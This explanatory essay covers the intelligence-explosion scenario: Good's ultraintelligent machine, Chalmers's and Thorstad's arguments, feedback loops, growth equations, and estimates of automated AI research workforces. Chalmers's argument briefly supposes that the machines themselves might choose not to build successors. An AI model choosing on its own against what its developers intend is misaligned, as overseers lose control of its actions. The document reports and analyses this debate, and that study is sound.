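# The intelligence explosion: what self-accelerating AI would mean for a society

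## What an intelligence explosion is and where the idea came from

An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so that progress that would otherwise take years happens in months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For a long time it interested mainly philosophers, some computer scientists and science fiction writers. It became a practical concern in the 2020s, when AI companies began handing parts of their research to the systems they were building. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such an explosion is possible, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and in places mixed.

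"Explosion" here describes only the speed of progress in AI itself, not whether the result would be good or bad. Whether medicine, industry or government would also speed up is a separate question.

### How people build and run AI systems

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training rather than by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and code, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers a little after each error. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. On the checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts and the procedure reinforces the ones that succeed.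 Running the finished model to answer a question or do a job is called inference. With enough hardware, a developer can run a great many copies of one model at the same time.

People in the field use "compute" to mean that hardware and the operations it carries out. Its main uses are training models, running them, and testing ideas in experiments. Algorithms determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. Its simplest measure is based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about two and a half a year. The figure is rough because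 it leaves out improvements in practical skills and does not account for methods whose benefit depends on the size of the model.

A developer can therefore make progress with more and better chips or with better software. "Software" has a broad meaning here. Chan and colleagues include data, algorithms, code and even how a laboratory manages its research.

An AI agent is a model connected to a program that lets it act. It can run code, open files, read the results and choose its next step, and it can repeat this for hours. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes, and confirmed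 a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally have taken two or three days.

Much of what AI researchers do resembles that episode. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Big new ideas come years apart. In between, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so they also test ideas on small models first and guess which will still work at full size. Newcomers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, while the most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Fully automating AI research would require automating that judgement as well as the coding.

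### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would also be better than people at designing its successors. He wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

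By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine beats everyone at everything intellectual, including AI research, so he did not need to say which abilities matter or in what order they might arrive. He also thought the step from human to superhuman ability would be small. He wrote that a machine with ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical, but that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not address the possibility, which Cunningham and colleagues raise against this passage, that better ideas become harder to find as research goes on.

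Good had already described the idea in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture printed by IBM. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. At that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur", and it would end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He expected the transition to be very short, because he thought no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was close to a critical size. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

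Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, used "explosive" more broadly, to describe development in science as a whole, with medicine making giant strides every month. A note explained the word as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". By 1965 the word was being applied to intelligence. These are separate claims, though easily confused, because AI could get better at improving AI without medicine advancing at anything like the same rate.

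Good's predicted dates for the machine were wrong. In 1959 he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought the machine more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. These errors are evidence that he was poor at forecasting dates, but they have little bearing on his conditional claim that such a machine would set off an explosion if people built it. Some of his technical guesses were much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement.

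Others reached similar ideas. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human abilities. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous as the "technological singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky, in *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list message of about 1999, claimed the term "seed AI" for a system that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

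The seed AI picture fits present systems poorly. The code that runs a modern model contributes little to its capability, since most of its ability comes from numbers set during training. Improving such a system mostly means gathering data, running experiments and training a successor, as a laboratory does. The loop therefore runs from one generation of models to the next, and it requires a great deal of hardware.

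### The scenario and its neighbours

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition has no exact threshold. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also set no cut-off for the speed in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, saying that any choice would be fairly arbitrary. Discussions of the idea also use several other terms, often as if they were synonyms.

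| Term | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI-driven compression of years of AI progress into months or less | Whether the pace keeps rising afterwards |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next | How fast this goes, and whether it fades |
| Superintelligence | AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work | How long it took to arrive |
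| Technological singularity | In Vinge's usage, the point where greater-than-human intelligence makes earlier models of the world useless | The route, which for Vinge could also run through biology |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | In Cunningham and colleagues' usage, AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute | How fast it is at the outset, and how long it lasts |

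The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, which had not happened by June 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration because it has a clear test, which is whether AI would still improve at a rising percentage rate if the number of researchers and the stock of training chips stayed fixed. If algorithmic efficiency doubled in a year under those conditions, then again in eight months, and again in five, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. If every doubling took a year, growth would be exponential and might be impressive, but it would not be accelerating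 in this sense. Even fully automated research could fail the test, because each doubling could still be harder than the last.

The same paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for a far more extreme case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations behave this way, but no physical process could follow them all the way. When a writer denies that an "intelligence explosion" is likely, readers should check which meaning is intended, because ten years of progress in six months would easily meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not this one.

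### Three feedback loops

Good wrote simply of machines designing machines. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI, and the loops differ greatly in how long each cycle takes.

In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and post-training methods, and these produce better AI systems. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, which was about three months as of March 2025. Post-training improvements take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and better chips then allow better AI. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would need about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and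 operate the factories to produce more chips. A new chip factory takes years to build.

The software loop is the fastest because no step has to wait for anything physical to be manufactured. A laboratory can use an improved model for the next round of research almost as soon as the model exists. Davidson and colleagues also expect this loop to be the first that AI can run without people. AI companies own their workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Much knowledge of chipmaking, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and hardware experiments must be done physically. Chip production also requires capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly compared with other areas of AI.

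These loops add to each other. If software improvements alone can drive an explosion while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues call an explosion that also needs better chip designs an AI-technology explosion, and one that needs all three loops a full-stack explosion. An explosion could therefore happen even if the software loop is weak, but it would probably be less sudden if it had to wait for chips.

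A sudden intelligence explosion requires the software loop to turn quickly and each turn to bring a large improvement. If each turn brought a smaller improvement than the one before, quick turns would just use up the available gains sooner.

### Some hard cases

If a laboratory automates its research, becomes ten times faster and then stays at that speed, it makes a year's worth of progress in about five weeks. Davidson and colleagues explicitly allow for an intelligence explosion of this kind, with one big jump in pace and no further acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms it is not an explosion, because there is no self-sustaining acceleration after the jump. Whether the term fits also depends on how long the fast period lasts. Three months at ten times the old pace bring two and a half years of progress, which fits "years into months" well enough, but one week brings only ten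 weeks of progress, and it would be odd to call that an explosion.

AI that is superhuman only in mathematics might transform that field, but it would start an intelligence explosion only if its mathematics sped up AI research, which also requires experiments, engineering and a sense of what is worth trying. Chan and colleagues think AI could surpass people in individual fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. A case in which AI improves rapidly only at AI research is harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for optimising AI research, from "broad" ones, which are valuable across the economy. If only the narrow ones improved rapidly, a laboratory's internal measures would show an explosion while the public noticed little change in what AI could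 do for it.

Running many more copies of a system that gets no smarter is, by itself, growth in the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. That many new experts would challenge a society even if they never improved. An explosion in the defined sense begins when the copies produce better or cheaper systems at a much higher rate than people did. Vinge made a related distinction between "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality running very fast, and a "strong" form that is different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The comparison may be too pessimistic for AI research, because much of the work is the incremental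 trial and error that Anthropic describes, and a large number of merely competent researchers can do a lot of that.

A loop in which robots and AI make more and better chips could take decades. Suppose they need ten years to produce a much larger and better stock of chips, the next equal step takes five years, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. This is recursive self-improvement from the start, and it is already speeding up by the second step, but for most of two decades nobody would see years of progress arrive in months. The third step still takes two and a half years. The fifth takes under eight months to make the progress that once took a decade, and by then the word "explosion" fits. Governments would have had most of twenty years to see it coming, so society would face a very different problem than in a software explosion, even if both lead to the same result.

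### Is there one thing that explodes?

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He objects to the concept of intelligence that the term assumes. In his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that intelligence is situational and that general intelligence does not exist. He describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and that most of that intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in individual heads. On this view, a machine that improved its own "brain" would soon be limited by the parts of the system it had not improved.

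The essay also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no search method beats brute force on randomly generated problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought nothing useful about the limits of AI followed from it. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum reply to Chollet, explains that the actual universe is far from random, and a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this one. Chollet further argued that people of extraordinary intelligence do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. The obvious reply to the argument that people do not recursively improve themselves is that people cannot copy, retrain or redesign their brains, while developers routinely do all of this to AI models.

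The claim about the environment is stronger, and these replies do not refute it. An AI researcher, human or artificial, needs chips, experimental results and data, and greater intelligence does not automatically supply them. This is a reason to expect limits on the speed of progress, but it does not show that a large acceleration is impossible.

The scenario also does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Good's wording invites that objection because he spoke of surpassing "all" intellectual activities. The later definition requires only that AI systems get better, very quickly, at the particular mix of skills that AI research uses. Economists do represent capability as a single number in their models, and Cunningham and colleagues concede that both common measures of it have flaws. Chollet's point is still a good reason to ask, of any claimed explosion, which abilities are growing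 and whether they are the ones that matter outside the laboratory.

In *Science* in March 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas described intelligence as growing through societies of agents and people. Their view counts against the idea of a single machine that wakes up and redesigns itself, but not against the software loop described above, which already involves a large population of AI researchers who divide up the work. Vinge had already listed large computer networks, together with their users, among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Good remarked in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

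The more important disagreement is probably about pace. If growth depends on people working alongside agents, its speed depends partly on human working hours, meetings and habits of trust, but these limit it less if agents can do most of the work without people. Choosing a definition can't settle which case is closer to the truth.

### Scenario and forecast

A forecast gives a probability and usually a date. A scenario describes something that could happen, so that people can work out its consequences and what they might do beforehand. Good offered both, and although the dates in his forecasts have passed, the scenario is still possible. Separating the two also helps when experts disagree as widely as they do here. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two views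 of AI's growing role in research. Some observers see it as the road to full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both groups can ask what a government should have ready if the first is right, without giving up their own views.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls and today's capabilities spread through the economy. This could happen if more compute and data cannot produce research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. Anthropic expects major changes even in this case. It says that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, so many that patching them became harder than finding them. This future leaves the most time to adapt of the three, but Anthropic thinks it is unlikely.

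In the second future, AI does most of the development work, while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes its evidence points to this future. Progress would still be limited by the parts of the process that have not sped up, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The company has already run into this limit, with so much new code that human review became a bottleneck. Whether the second future includes an intelligence explosion depends on how much such bottlenecks slow progress. The definition does not require full automation, so a laboratory with a handful of people at the top could in principle qualify.

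The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and people mostly oversee and check the work. The pace would then depend on how much compute is available or how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. This future is the closest to Good's idea, but an explosion would still not be automatic, because the systems could build their successors slowly if chips were scarce. Anthropic calls this future plausible but not inevitable.

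Anthropic's ranking of the three futures deserves some caution because the company builds and sells the systems in question and relies heavily on its own internal data and on trends it expects to continue. Its description of the third future is more restrained than one might expect from a company in that position. In that future, laboratories could run at the speed of their computers while most people still felt a pace set by slower processes. Anthropic writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates.

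## The argument that automated AI research would speed itself up

Anthropic's third future, in which AI systems build their own successors, becomes an intelligence explosion only if each round of improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research as well as the people who do it now.
2. Developers can run very many copies of such a system at once.
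3. Better AI enlarges this workforce, because more copies fit on the same chips or because each copy does better work.
4. The workforce grows fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

If all four are true, the result is what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If only the fourth is false, adding so many artificial researchers may still speed up progress a lot at first, but each improvement after that takes longer than the one before.

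Good's 1965 version covers only part of this argument. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine supplies the first premise, but in his famous passage he then reasoned only about the machines' quality and didn't mention copies. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, added a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers in 1985. Good also assumed that the improvements would stay large. If the first successor is 10% better than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, every machine designs a better one, but the total improvement levels off at about 21%.

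### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tries to make each step explicit. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that human-level AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something stops the systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors. "Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A thirty-year climb from human-level AI to superintelligence would therefore match his prediction, although it need not involve an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

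The step from AI+ to AI++ works like a mathematical proof by induction. If every system can design a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed margin, a long enough chain of successors will reach superintelligence. Chalmers justifies this premise with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

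He saw that the thesis might fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish from one generation to the next. He answered the last point briefly, writing that small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example was Turing, who designed a computer when the average person designed nothing important. He added that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. He thought these obstacles were less likely to prevent an explosion than a choice by people, or the machines themselves, not to build successors.

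The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions exclude such a series, since each step must be at least as large as the fixed margin. His answer is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real systems could keep improving by that much. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses to his article had concentrated on it.

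A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody, which he passed on. A "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher, could teach even better teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may make the gains shrink. AI design might differ from teaching in both respects. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish the conclusion, and somebody has to measure how quickly the gains shrink.

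Chalmers's argument, however, applies to any ability for which having more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems that have it. It therefore avoids Chollet's complaint that the argument depends on intelligence being a single quantity. Programming might be one such ability. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would then grow to the extent that they correlate with it, and Chalmers called how far they do an open question.

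### Thorstad and the fishing pond

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument fails because of its growth assumptions (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, so the rapid progress of AI since 2024 does not by itself answer his objection. He denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above the human average. He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed.

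His main objection is that research has diminishing returns. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the first fish are easy to catch and later ones take hours, days or weeks. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Even Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not help, because discoveries become harder to make no matter who does the research.

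Thorstad uses the same history against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* also defended an intelligence explosion. Bostrom illustrated his model with AI systems whose capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant research effort, which he said was roughly in line with Moore's law plus software advances. He then derived growth that became infinite at 18 months. Because research effort had actually risen eighteenfold, the derivation has no historical support. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the Turing example, which comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

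These criticisms are fair, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom showed that growth would accelerate for long. But the evidence about drugs, crops and chips shows only that ideas become harder to find, which most defenders of an explosion accept, and not that this happens faster than an automated workforce would grow. Moore's law counts in favour of an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of output. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives similar figures based on the falling cost of computing, about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though both may be too high. Chips never caused an explosion because they did not do the research,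 so companies had to supply the extra effort by hiring and spending.

Thorstad's stronger argument is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. If this pattern holds, even an explosion of inputs may produce only steady gains in intelligence.

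The ability to copy AI systems partly answers this objection. If a system can already do the research, halving the cost of running it doubles the number of researchers on the same budget, and this doesn't require a measure of their intelligence. The objection still applies when software progress makes systems smarter rather than cheaper, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

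Thorstad also argues against a more extreme scenario than the one that now concerns policymakers. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Compressing several years of AI progress into a few months might require going no further than that.

### Counting the artificial researchers

The most recent estimate of the size of an automated workforce comes from Chan and colleagues (September 2026). Most of the paper's 22 authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, work at universities and research institutes. Four work at AI companies: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek at Anthropic (Korinek is also at the University of Virginia), and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not independent of Forethought's earlier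 work. AI companies have a commercial interest in people believing that their products will soon be very powerful. But the paper also proposes that governments consider making those companies report on their research and submit to audits, which is less obviously in their interest.

The estimate is a division. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough computing capacity to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. So:

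10¹³ tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million, though the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation estimates only the size of the workforce. It assumes that the systems have reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. The token count measures how much text the models produced during their runs, which may be far less than they would need to match an expert at a whole day's work. The estimate also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, though much of it serves customers.

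Forethought says the cost assumption could fail if the first systems to match human experts need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to produce what a person produces in one. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, roughly the number that leading companies already employ. But this shortfall might not last. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware. At those rates, a workforce on a fixed budget would grow a hundredfold in roughly eight months to two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

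A hundred times as many researchers would not necessarily make progress a hundred times faster, because they may duplicate each other's work or wait for results that only one of them can produce. Chan and colleagues argue that numbers still matter, since progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This thought experiment is persuasive about losing researchers, but adding them may have a smaller effect. A laboratory that loses nine tenths of its staff also loses people it cannot do without, whereas the millionth extra researcher may contribute almost nothing.

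### The race between workforce and difficulty

Forethought uses a toy model to illustrate how a growing research workforce can be offset by ideas that get harder to find. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. Suppose that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

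Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. It is still harder than the first, but two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every later doubling also took 75% as long as the one before, software quality would become infinite eight months after the start. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency requires less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it requires more.

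Economists write the same idea as an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the speed-up is smaller because researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β, which rises with research labour and falls as ideas become harder to find.

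E depends on hiring while people do the research, and on A once research is fully automated. If A measures how efficiently models run, doubling it doubles the number of artificial researchers that the same chips can support, so E is proportional to A. If A measures how efficiently developers can train models, doubling it yields a more capable system instead. E is then proportional to A only if the effective number of researchers rises in step with capability, which Chan and colleagues call a potentially questionable assumption.

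With E proportional to A, the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). How it changes as the software improves depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the "returns to research effort". When research effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

An r below 1 rules out a lasting acceleration but not a burst of very fast progress. Forethought works through a case with r at 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in ten months before the slowdown becomes serious. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to a year of present-day progress from software and hardware together.

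### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01. These are averages of central estimates for three fields from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency.

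| Doubling of software quality | Length in months | Months since full automation | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

The pace passes ten times its starting value during the ninth doubling, about 17 months after full automation. By then the same chips yield roughly 500 times as much as at the start, so the example works only if software can improve at least that much.

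The example is cautious in starting from the pace that human researchers achieve now, with no immediate speedup from adding millions of AI researchers. Forethought guesses that adding them might cut the doubling time to a month or two. But the example is also optimistic because it leaves out any shortage of compute or data.

The figure of 17 months is also less certain than the conclusion that progress accelerates. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up, but how fast it speeds up depends on the difference between them. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months and require software more than 100,000 times better. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data give poor estimates of the separate exponents, and hope only that the ratio is more reliable. This example uses an average λ of 1.40, but they call earlier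 estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, because such a value means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress.

### What the data say about r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured output by how quickly the compute or data needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen. They measured input by counting each field's research papers in a public database, reasoning that more papers mean more researchers or more productive ones. Because they had only an average growth rate for each field's output, not yearly figures, they used a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit.

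The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. All three are above the threshold, but they are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which progress would fade.

Ho and Whitfill also measured input by the growth of staff and compute at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Compute grew faster than staff, and they gave it about two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. If staff make up the remaining third, their growth figures imply an r of about 0.96, very close to the threshold and well below the 1.9 implied by paper counts for language models. This measure leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would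 raise r.

A calculation in an appendix to the same article is more damaging. All these estimates, including the range of 1.2 to 1.9, come from years when researchers had more and more compute for their experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, only the labour would grow. Using a standard economic formula that lets extra labour make up for some of the missing compute, Ho and Whitfill find that r should be about a third of its estimated value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues leave this adjustment out of their 17-month example and treat compute as a separate obstacle on which the evidence is mixed.

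There are other reasons to think the true value is lower. Some of the best software ideas, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Growing compute may have kept making new ideas easy to find, and a fixed stock of chips would stop that. A good measure of intelligence, if one existed, would probably also have grown more slowly than measures of efficiency.

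Accounting for other omitted factors would raise r. Most estimates ignore progress in post-training and in the software that lets models use tools. They also treat making researchers better as equivalent to adding more of them. If no number of mediocre scientists can replace one genius, making the systems smarter would help research more than the model implies.

Paper counts could understate or overstate the relevant research. A count of language papers misses some work that mattered, such as residual connections, a technique language models use that came from computer vision, while a count of all AI papers would include a lot of irrelevant work. The equation itself comes from the study of whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely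 many researchers would finish everything at once, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Forethought reached a broadly similar position by a less formal route. Drawing on earlier work by Epoch AI, it reports central values of r of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 0.8 for computer chess. It then raises its estimate, perhaps by up to a factor of two for post-training and similar gains and by another factor of two for new capabilities, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. With hardware held constant, it lowers this to about 0.5 to 2. The evidence overlaps heavily with Ho and Whitfill's, and the adjustments are judgements, so the agreement between the two should not add much confidence. Forethought makes a smaller deduction for fixed hardware than Ho and Whitfill's formula does, partly because it expects artificial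 researchers to find ways of learning more from small experiments. A later model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumes a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

The published estimates therefore make acceleration plausible without showing that it is more likely than not. Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from statistics on past research, and that experiments would now be more useful. They propose, for example, randomly assigning different amounts of compute to groups of researchers and measuring how much each group discovers.

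## What could hold the acceleration back

Even if r is above 1, millions of artificial researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, data to train their successors, and people for any task they could not do themselves. Some of their work would also have to wait for earlier work to finish. Any of these limits could slow or stop the feedback loop, and there is less evidence on them than on r. Chan and colleagues found no direct measurements of how far human-only tasks or slow processes would hold back progress.

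### Chips for experiments

Researchers test a new training method by training models with and without it. In a software intelligence explosion, the research workforce grows while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so each researcher has less and less compute for these tests. Labour and compute are substitutes if researchers can make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller size. They are complements if every promising idea needs a large test, because extra researchers then mostly wait for the same machines.

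Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per worker by σ per cent. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows what happens in a laboratory where both inputs start with equal weight and only the workforce grows.

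| Number of researchers | Research effort if σ is 0.5 | Research effort if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as many | just under 2 times | about 270 times |
| No limit | never more than 2 times | no limit |

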